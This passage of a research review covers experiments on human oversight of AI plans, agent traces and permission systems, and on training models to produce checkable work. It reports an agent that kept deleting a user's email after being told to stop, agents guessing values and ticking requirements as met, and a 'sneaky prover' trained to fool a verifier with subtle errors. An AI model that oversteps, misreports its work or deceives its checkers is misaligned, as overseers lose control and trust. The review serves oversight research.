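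Siu and colleagues also searched a large database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic along with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret the specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none built that research into its method. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

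### Does the tendency to accept hold up?

The three-way answer could have exaggerated the effect, because people who sensed that a specification was faulty still had to choose between two reasons, a step that valid specifications didn't require. A similar pattern appeared in an experiment with programmers that didn't have this complication.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Language models had written the assertions, and the faulty ones contained the models' own mistakes. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, and more experienced programmers did no better.

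One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would have raised an error on some correct results. Of the programmers who saw it, 10% noticed the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion recognised it as correct. Across all the functions, programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

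Some of the assertions came with an explanation in plain English. Even accurate explanations didn't significantly improve the programmers' judgements. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no explanation. That difference may be due to chance, but programmers did significantly worse with incomplete explanations than with accurate ones, and they were more confident than when they had no explanation. Incomplete explanations are a realistic risk for optimizers, because the best explanations in Lera-Leri and colleagues' experiment omitted about 15% of the reasons.

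In a follow-up study from Lincoln Laboratory, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to draw example paths to support their answers. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a simpler game, and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

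| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. With only about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of five or ten points, but even 67% accuracy would be far too low for approving a robot.

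The tendency to accept didn't reappear, as whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. This may be because the choice of answers was simpler, or because the experiment was smaller, with roughly a quarter as many verdicts as the first. The number of answers is unlikely to explain the whole tendency, since Kaufman and Murali's programmers showed it when they only had to say whether an assertion was correct. The tendency is probably real but dependent on the task.

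The paths show why the exercise helped so little. When a specification allowed a loss, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely than the others to have drawn paths that obeyed the specification. They understood the rules well enough to find winning plans, but finding three of them doesn't prove that every allowed plan wins. One participant had a better method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Kaufman and Murali noticed a related habit when they asked ten more programmers to think aloud. These programmers mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had.

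Hurley and colleagues therefore suggest software that automatically shows the approver borderline cases. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer. Both ideas fit the evidence, but neither paper tests them.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Checking whether one output follows from a rule is easier than checking everything the rule allows. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues at Harvard (2018) measured how the wording of the rules affects the easier task. They told 600 online workers that a computer had learned the food preferences of various aliens. For each question, workers read the alien's situation, a set of if-then rules and a recommended meal, then judged whether the meal followed from the rules. In half of the questions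 it didn't. A parallel version used medicines instead of meals.

Some rule sets defined a new concept in one line and used it in another. For example, one line might define "windy" as the alien coughing or checking the news, and a later line would specify what the alien eats when it is windy. Other rule sets wrote out the full condition wherever it applied.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiment with 900 recruits and added two tasks: predicting what the rules would recommend, and working out whether a change in the situation would alter the answer. The table gives the estimated change in seconds per question, for correct answers only. The 2019 figures cover all three tasks.

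| Change to the rules | Meals, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Meals, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

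New concepts slowed people down the most. Repeating a condition had a weak effect that was not significant in 2019. Surprisingly, people were much faster when a concept was written out in full than when it was given a name. A name shortens the rules, but the reader has to find the definition and then apply it to the line that uses the name.

If these figures carry over to rosters, a manager who checks 50 duties against rules with three extra defined terms would need about 15 more minutes. The figures also suggest that a measure of a rule's simplicity should count its defined terms as well as its questions. Goerigk and Hartisch count only the questions. For example, "Is a stranded worker on nights?" is one question, but the manager also has to look up what "stranded" means.

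Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. In 2018, longer rule sets led to slightly more errors and new concepts to slightly fewer, though both effects were clear only for medicines. In 2019, none of the changes had a significant effect. But these experiments favoured careful checkers, because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and analysed only those who had passed the practice questions (452 people in 2018 and 367 in 2019). In pilot studies, time limits made accuracy much worse. An approver with only an hour to check a timetable may therefore make errors that these participants avoided by taking longer.

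Participants also rated how easy each set of rules was to use. Their ratings fell as the rules became longer or introduced more concepts, so the ratings tracked speed much better than accuracy. Lage and colleagues point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which may have affected their ratings. A designer who chose the best-rated rules would have saved people time without necessarily helping them catch more errors.

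### Repairing schedules at Terranova

Among these experiments, the one at Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities, was the closest to an approver's daily work. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) extended the scheduling checks of Čyras and colleagues to cover travel, workers' skills and equipment. They built these checks into a tool that shows users what is wrong with a schedule and suggests changes.

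Twenty-eight employees received schedules that broke a rule or wasted time or distance, and had to produce better ones. In one question, one worker had one job and another had three, and a correct repair moved a job from the second worker to the first. Most questions also asked for the longest time or distance that any worker would have under the new schedule. Each employee did half of the questions by hand and half with the tool, and the researchers varied which half came with the tool.

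Participants answered 74% of questions correctly with the tool and 54% by hand. The median time per question was 71 seconds with the tool and 368 seconds by hand. The gain in speed is so large that it is almost certainly real, but the gain in accuracy is less certain, partly because the statistical test treated 608 answers from 28 people as if they were independent.

The researchers also used the tool's own checks to decide whether a schedule was correct, although a schedule can pass such checks without being the best. On one question, the tool recommended a suboptimal schedule, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal only by the tool's standards. On some questions, people working by hand found better schedules than the tool's first suggestion.

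The tool did worst on a question where one job needed two pieces of equipment held by different workers. It repeatedly suggested moving the job, which could not help. Respondents had to move a piece of equipment first, and only 29% produced a correct schedule.

It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed. The tool calculated costs, drew diagrams and listed possible changes, any of which would save time. Isolating the effect of the explanations would have required a third condition with the same calculations and suggestions but no explanations. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a faulty schedule, because participants knew from the start that they had to improve it.

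### How common the faults were, and where they lay

The experiments differ in ways that affect what an approver can learn from them.

| Study | Participants | Share of faulty items | Source of the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | General public and formal-logic researchers | Half | Researchers |
| Kaufman and Murali | Programmers | Half | Language models |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Online workers | Half | Researchers |
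| Leigh and colleagues | Employees of a scheduling-software firm | Nearly all | Researchers |

Faults are probably rarer in real plans, which makes a rejection more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose that 7.3% of plans are faulty, as in Li, Huang and colleagues' experiment, and that approvers judge them as well as Kaufman and Murali's programmers judged assertions. Out of 1,000 plans, they would reject 36 of the 73 faulty ones and 242 of the 927 good ones. Seven out of eight rejections would be false alarms, and 5.2% of the accepted plans would still be faulty. Real approvers might well reject fewer plans, because they would soon tire of false alarms, but then they would also catch fewer faults.

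These studies mostly address the first of the approver's three questions, whether a plan obeys its stated rules. The Harvard experiments test this directly. The Terranova study also briefly addresses the second, whether the plan is as good as claimed, but only by the tool's standard. None of the experiments gave people a false claim of optimality, a bound to check or a cost estimate that was too low. No participant had to use anything like the six prices that certify the roster, so the claim that a manager with school arithmetic could do so is based on the simplicity of the sums.

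No experiment has tested the third question, whether the stated problem includes what matters. The capture-the-flag study comes closest, because a specification could leave out something essential, such as the need to bring the flag home. But the researchers had given participants the full rules of the game, so they could find every fault by comparing the specification with those rules. A manager who checks the roster for Ana, Ben and Chloe has no comparable list of requirements that mentions the taxi.

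This gap is partly a result of good experimental practice. Narayanan and colleagues invented aliens so that nobody could draw on outside knowledge, because that would have made the participants hard to compare. But an approver needs outside knowledge to notice a missing cost. To test whether managers notice the missing taxi fare, a researcher could mention in a long briefing, an hour before they see the roster, that Ana has no car and that the last bus leaves before midnight. The experiment would be worth running because missing requirements do a lot of harm. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

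## Experiments on people reviewing the plans of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by searching the web, sending email or making payments. Many agents show the user a plan before they start, and the user must decide whether to approve it.

Suppose the manager asks an agent to find the cheapest roster for Ana, Ben and Chloe and tell them about it. The agent might propose to look up the pay rates, find the cheapest roster and email it to the staff. This plan is a few lines of prose and, unlike a solver's model, has no fixed objective or list of constraints. The manager can't tell from it whether the agent will count taxi fares, and no certificate could prove the plan optimal without an exact objective.

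Approving an agent's plan also gives a manager less control than signing a solver's roster. The signed roster takes effect, but the plan only describes what the agent is expected to do, and the agent may do something else, such as emailing the staff before the manager has seen the result.

### Asking what a plan takes for granted

Prose has the advantage that anyone can question it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Microsoft Research (2026) tested whether people judge an agent's plan better when software makes them answer a question about it first.

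Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of office writing, such as an analysis of product reviews and a tidied-up version of council minutes. GPT-4o had written a plan for each piece and a draft that followed the plan. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and their drafts had the same fault. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's question, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the fault.

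One group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed. A second group named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. These were the only two groups whose overreliance differed significantly. The experiment therefore supports asking about assumptions rather than "what if", but it doesn't show that either question is better than no question.

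An appendix seems to contradict even this. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it lists the assumptions group's accuracy as 33%, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 52% for the control group. But it also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, the reverse of the main results. Both contradictions would disappear if the figures labelled as accuracy were error rates, and the accompanying text does describe the 33% as a good result.

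Ghosh and colleagues report that looking for assumptions didn't add to people's overall mental load, and that people found it less demanding than answering both questions. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. They also rated "what if" as more helpful than looking for assumptions, but that difference was not significant.

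Interviews with 12 other people suggest why asking about assumptions helps. While naming them, one participant realised that the plan relied on information missing from the source material. Another noticed that it favoured one group's point of view, which the task hadn't asked for. Both discoveries are like remembering the taxi. If the roster agent plans to "compare total pay", the assumption is that nothing else about a roster costs money. A manager who has to state this assumption has a fair chance of thinking of the bus.

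The software let participants choose from assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step. Participants could add their own, but an approver who only picks from a list will miss whatever the model left out. Designers also can't count on people reading the plan, since only four of the 12 interviewees looked at it first, while five concentrated on the draft.

### Taking part in planning and in execution

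A user can also edit the plan, or supervise the agent while it works. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested the two separately. Their 248 participants used an agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the plan before the agent started, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed correctly.

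| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights (sound plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
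| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, mainly because people damaged good ones. The quality of all three good plans fell, and the alarm task failed significantly more often as a result. But editing helped with the currency exchange. The original plan had put two transactions into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. Some participants noticed this and split the step.

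Supervising the execution made a significant difference only to the trip. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who saw the choice could correct it, though most still ended up with the wrong trip.

Neither kind of involvement helped people judge what to trust. In all four groups, people correctly judged whether to trust the plan about half the time, and whether to trust the outcome about 65% of the time. The figure for plans slightly understates their judgment, because it counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, even though the credit card plan worked 78% of the time without any help. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked as written, yet at least 80% of the people who saw it unedited trusted it. This resembles people's tendency to accept faulty specifications and assertions.

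GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and current agents would probably write fewer flawed plans. People editing those plans would then have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to make a sound plan worse. Editing plans also increased participants' mental load, time pressure and frustration.

### Explanations and revised plans

If users aren't good at repairing plans, the agent could explain its plan or revise it for them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches with 30 people in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. The plans told a robot with two grippers how to move balls between rooms. Some came from Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches systematically for a valid sequence of actions, and these were always correct. The rest came from GPT-4o and were correct half the time.

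Participants judged 88% of the classical planner's plans correctly and 76% of the language model's. Someone who accepted every plan would have scored 100% on the classical planner's and 50% on the language model's, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the classical plans were easier to check.

When explanations accompanied the language model's plans, accuracy rose significantly, from 76% to 88%. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and began each one by saying whether the plan was right, for example "This plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps of moving ball4". Participants read this before giving their verdict, so the result mostly measures whether people believe a correct answer when they get one, and 12% of their verdicts were still wrong. An agent's own explanation would be less reliable, since language models can give false reasons for a plan, as GPT-4o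 did with the university degree.

Participants' trust depended on whether the plans were correct, and explanations had no significant effect on it. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the classical planner rose from 5.7 to 6.3 after participants learned how its plans had turned out, while trust in the plain language model stayed at about 3.9.

In the version with revision, participants chose a step and the model rewrote the plan from there. Trust was higher than in the plain version (4.5 compared with 3.9) and accuracy was lower (69% compared with 76%), but neither difference was significant, so this is only weak evidence that revision makes people less careful. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants expected a revised plan to be a corrected one. But the same model wrote both plans, so the revised plan needs as much checking as the original.

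### Reading the record of what an agent did

Many agents also keep a record of their actions, known as a trace, which the user can read afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces, each with 12 participants. All the participants worked for a large technology company, and the agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser.

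In the first study, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people realised this, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment. The record contained the necessary details, but participants found it long and repetitive.

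The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished tasks.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments point to a weakness in the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website and looked up a price, but a reader can approve of every step without learning that the price was a guess.

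For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant part of the record. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and two of each four were wrong. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface (37 of 48) and 73% without it (35 of 48).

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so they got no better at finding faults. The small gain of two correct verdicts came from participants rejecting fewer right answers.

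People who caught an error seemed to do so faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But the study had too few participants to rule out no saving. More worryingly, people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements raised their confidence. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong.

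An approver should therefore be wary of a checklist that the agent has filled in. The list of requirements is useful for knowing what to check, but the agent's ticks can make it look as if the checking is already done.

### Approving each action or setting rules

A user can approve or refuse an agent's individual actions instead of judging a whole plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

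One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions, approved some and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
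|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, their difference from approving every action is statistically significant, but their difference from automated review is not.

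The rules were weak largely because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left most decisions for later. As a result, users were asked about 199 of the 245 out-of-task actions in this group, and they approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more. For private information, "never" would have blocked every out-of-task action without stopping anything useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule.

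It is less clear why people in this group approved so many requests. "Never" rules had already removed some of the actions that the strictest users would have refused, which raised the approval rate for the rest. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the group let through 60% of all out-of-task actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risks, but the experiment can't test that.

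People also did the blocking in the automated-review group, because the reviewing model referred all seven out-of-task actions to the user.

Some approvals may have been sensible, because the experiment counted any action the user hadn't requested as out-of-task, whether or not it did harm. For example, in each group, at least 84% of the people asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight agreed, and many travellers would welcome the call. But users in the standing-rules group also approved 24 of 56 out-of-task requests for actions that they had said, before the simulation, the agent should never take.

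Participants felt equally in control under all three systems, so a firm that surveyed its managers would learn little about how much such a system blocks.

### When the agent does something else

These experiments assume that the agent waits for permission, but Yan describes one that didn't. A safety researcher had told the agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to read, and no other software enforced it.

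Putting a separate program between the agent and its tools is more dependable, because the program can block a forbidden request before it reaches the email account. Yan built one that uses a language model to identify which rules apply to each tool, based on the tool's description. The program can enforce a rule only if the model identifies that the rule applies, and in a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

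Even an agent that follows a good plan can carry it out badly. In the experiment by He and colleagues, plans with the highest quality rating led to a correct result only 67% of the time. Reviewing the plan also could not have revealed the aquarium error, because the agent had no reason to guess the child's price until its search for the price failed. Approving a plan therefore settles the agent's approach but leaves many decisions to be made along the way.

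The approver needs a way to find out about those decisions. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose basing reports on evidence of the agent's behaviour instead of the agent's own summary. Their software divides the record into small pieces, such as a message or a command with its result, and links each piece to its source. It then groups the pieces by activity, so the user's request appears next to what the agent did. A second AI model, the monitor, reads these groups and lists the decisions the user should check, with the evidence for each.

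Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors of programming work. One experiment used 500 small changes to programs. The changed programs still passed their existing tests but no longer did what their documentation described. For example, a program meant to count only exact matches as correct might now accept any answer with a similar meaning. An approver who had agreed to the documentation and seen the tests pass would have had no sign of the change.

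Another test used 100 real sessions between programmers and agents, each cut off just before the programmer objected. The monitor had to find the decision that caused the objection. In one example, an agent tidying up after a session risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. Organising the evidence improved the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best score was still only 0.52 out of 1.

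These tests measured what AI monitors can find, not whether people make better decisions with the resulting reports. The reports might not improve decisions, since the linked checklist also connected claims to evidence, and people in that experiment became more confident without catching more errors. Reports also come too late to prevent the damage when an agent has already deleted email or completed a payment, though a report on finished code can arrive before anyone uses the code.

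### Many approvals or a few

The strongest practical objection to approving every action is the time it takes. In Yan's experiment, people who did this spent about eight seconds on each action. At that rate, approving 1,000 actions would take a user more than two hours, which they could spend doing some of the work themselves.

After many harmless requests, people may also stop reading and approve everything by habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Yan cites earlier research on it, but this experiment was too short to test it, with at most 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes. The group with the most requests approved the smallest share of out-of-task actions. There is no reason to expect that result to last through a working day, but none of these six studies measured how quickly attention declines.

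Alternatively, the agent can ask only about decisions that matter. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that asking about every choice would overburden users, though their participants liked it when the agent asked clarifying questions, and two wanted it to ask them all in a single interruption. The result from the Japan trip task also supports asking selectively, because most of the benefit of supervision came from one decision, the choice of itinerary. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

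The roster agent might need only one approval, just before it emails the staff. The request could show the proposed roster and the agent's main assumption, that pay is the only cost. This would help the manager more than separate requests to open the pay table and add up the totals, because it comes when the manager can still change the roster and draws attention to what the agent left out.

A person or a program has to choose these moments, though, and any important decision it overlooks will go ahead without approval. The automated reviewer in Yan's experiment chose very well, letting eight of the 11 necessary actions through without asking and referring every out-of-task action to the user. But its script was short and described each action clearly. The monitors that Sun and colleagues tested on real programming sessions had a much harder job and often missed the decision that mattered.

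Asking people at the right time also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the automated-review group, every out-of-task action reached people with a plain description and a button to refuse it, yet they approved 46% of these actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who were asked about every action. The automated-review group had fewer requests and spent about 12 seconds on each, 50% longer than the other group. Their requests included fewer routine actions, which may account for the extra time, so the comparison can't show how carefully they read.

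## Training AI systems to produce work a weaker checker can judge

Asking people at the right moment didn't stop them from approving actions they should have refused. Another approach is to train the system to produce answers that are easier to check. Most experiments with this approach use problems with known answers and a small AI model as the checker.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) define checkability by two properties in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Completeness means that the system always gives correct solutions and the checker accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, even if a system of the same kind wrote it to deceive. A manager who signs every roster accepts all the good ones but has no soundness, because they accept the bad ones too. Kaufman and Murali's programmers fell short on both properties when they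 judged assertions, and more so on soundness.

Soundness is harder to test, because researchers can try many deceptive solutions but never all of them. Soundness also covers only deceptive systems of the same kind as the honest one. If a firm replaced its planning software with a more capable system, it could no longer assume that the old checker was sound.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI built on a game that other researchers proposed in 2021. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The prover plays one of two roles, set by its instructions.

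| Player | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones |
| Helpful prover | Correct solutions that the verifier scores highly |
| Sneaky prover | Incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly |

Each round has the same steps:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, using the known answers to tell which are which.
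2. The prover practises both roles on a separate set of problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, to the training data for the next round.

Both models then start again from their original state, so only the verifier's training data carries over. A trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

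The exact reward matters. The software compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. A sneaky solution that scores 0.5 above average gets a reward of 0.5 if it is wrong and −0.5 if it is right, and any solution below average gets −1. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty for every solution that didn't fit its role, but the two roles then developed different styles, which probably let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

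The verifier's size also matters. The game worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows how the deception changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The later solution's arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the error only by going back to the question. An optimization model has the same kind of error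 when it misstates the problem and is then solved correctly.

### What people could judge, and the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

When the prover was trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were usually right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

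With the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate each round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had trained on human-written mathematics. The game therefore kept solutions readable while the prover got better at mathematics, but it didn't make them easier to judge than they had been at the start.

The prover improved less than the version trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for that version. This 20-percentage-point loss is the legibility tax. It isn't comparable with the extra cost of a checkable plan in optimization, because a roster that costs 5% more still covers every shift, while the legibility tax means more wrong answers.

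To estimate roughly how much the tax matters, suppose people misjudge 15% of the game-trained prover's solutions and 30% of the other prover's, whether the solutions are right or wrong.

| Out of 100 problems | Trained only for correctness | Trained with the game |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 56 | 51 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 6 |

On these assumptions, as many errors get past the checker with the more readable system, because it makes twice as many. The calculation probably underrates the game, since contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the correctness-only prover couldn't reliably solve, which is where its wrong answers would be. But making work easier to check clearly isn't enough if the system producing it becomes much less accurate.

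The game also trains a model, the sneaky prover, to deceive people. In a pilot study, ten contractors caught fewer of its errors in later rounds. They all saw the rounds in the same order over about a month, so learning or tiredness may have distorted the results. A model like this could still be useful for testing approvers, because experiments on them have mostly relied on faults that researchers invented.

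### Letting one model solve and another explain

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose partly because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested using one model to find the answer and another to turn the working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee's version trains a solver only for correctness and then leaves it unchanged, while a second model, the translator, rewrites each solution for a small verifier.

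The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it earns rewards for keeping the solver's answer and making it convincing. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee also redefine completeness so that the verifier must accept correct answers, but the system doesn't have to solve every problem.

They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

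| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, but the design nearly guarantees this, because a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would score 57.0%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check, which is what matters. They observed that the solutions generally became shorter and better organized, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

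The ordinary game's 22.3% may also make the tax look larger than it is. Its prover had to write a proof without working on the problem first, while the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the difference. The models were also small and old by the standards of early 2026. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which was released in 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

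When the solver is wrong, the theoretical version of the game rewards both the faithful and the sneaky translator for making the wrong answer convincing, so the verifier is the only safeguard against accepting it. An approver should therefore treat a faithful rewriting as an accurate account of the solver's conclusion, but the conclusion itself may be false.

### Evidence from newer models

Later work has tested whether weak models can use the reasoning of stronger ones. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They gave the beginning of each correct one to a much smaller model and checked whether it could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, came first, so high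 accuracy evidently doesn't rule out reasoning that a weaker model can use. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was only weakly negative (−0.39).

Longer reasoning generally helped the small models more, so the shorter solutions in Kim and Lee's experiment may not have been easier to check. A person with 45 seconds to check a solution might still prefer a shorter one.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether complete solutions were right. On mathematics, the models did better with reasoning that had scored well on the first test. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for length. Their explanation is that a checker can redo a calculation from the text, but can't work out a scientific fact it doesn't know.

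Training can also improve reasoning without a separate translator. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question. Software first removes the stated answer from the reasoning. After training only for correct answers, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse on this test in 17 of 40 tasks. Adding the test to the reward improved the model's reasoning with no clear loss of accuracy.

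That reward checks only whether the reasoning points clearly to an answer, so a clear argument for a wrong answer passes. The training also has no sneaky role to teach the checker to resist such arguments. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) proposes a reward tied more closely to the truth. The method cuts off the reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the reward only if a second model can continue from there to the correct answer. This still doesn't train the second model to catch deception.

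### Rewarding only what the overseer can follow

An agent that acts in several steps can cheat without any single step revealing it. An early step may look harmless but make later cheating harder to detect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a training method meant to prevent this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

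reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term, so the action is judged by

reward now + the overseer's approval now.

The overseer's approval of a step reflects how useful the overseer expects it to be later. If a step helps only through a strategy the overseer can't follow, the step gets no extra approval, so training doesn't reinforce it. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognize the strategy as harmful.

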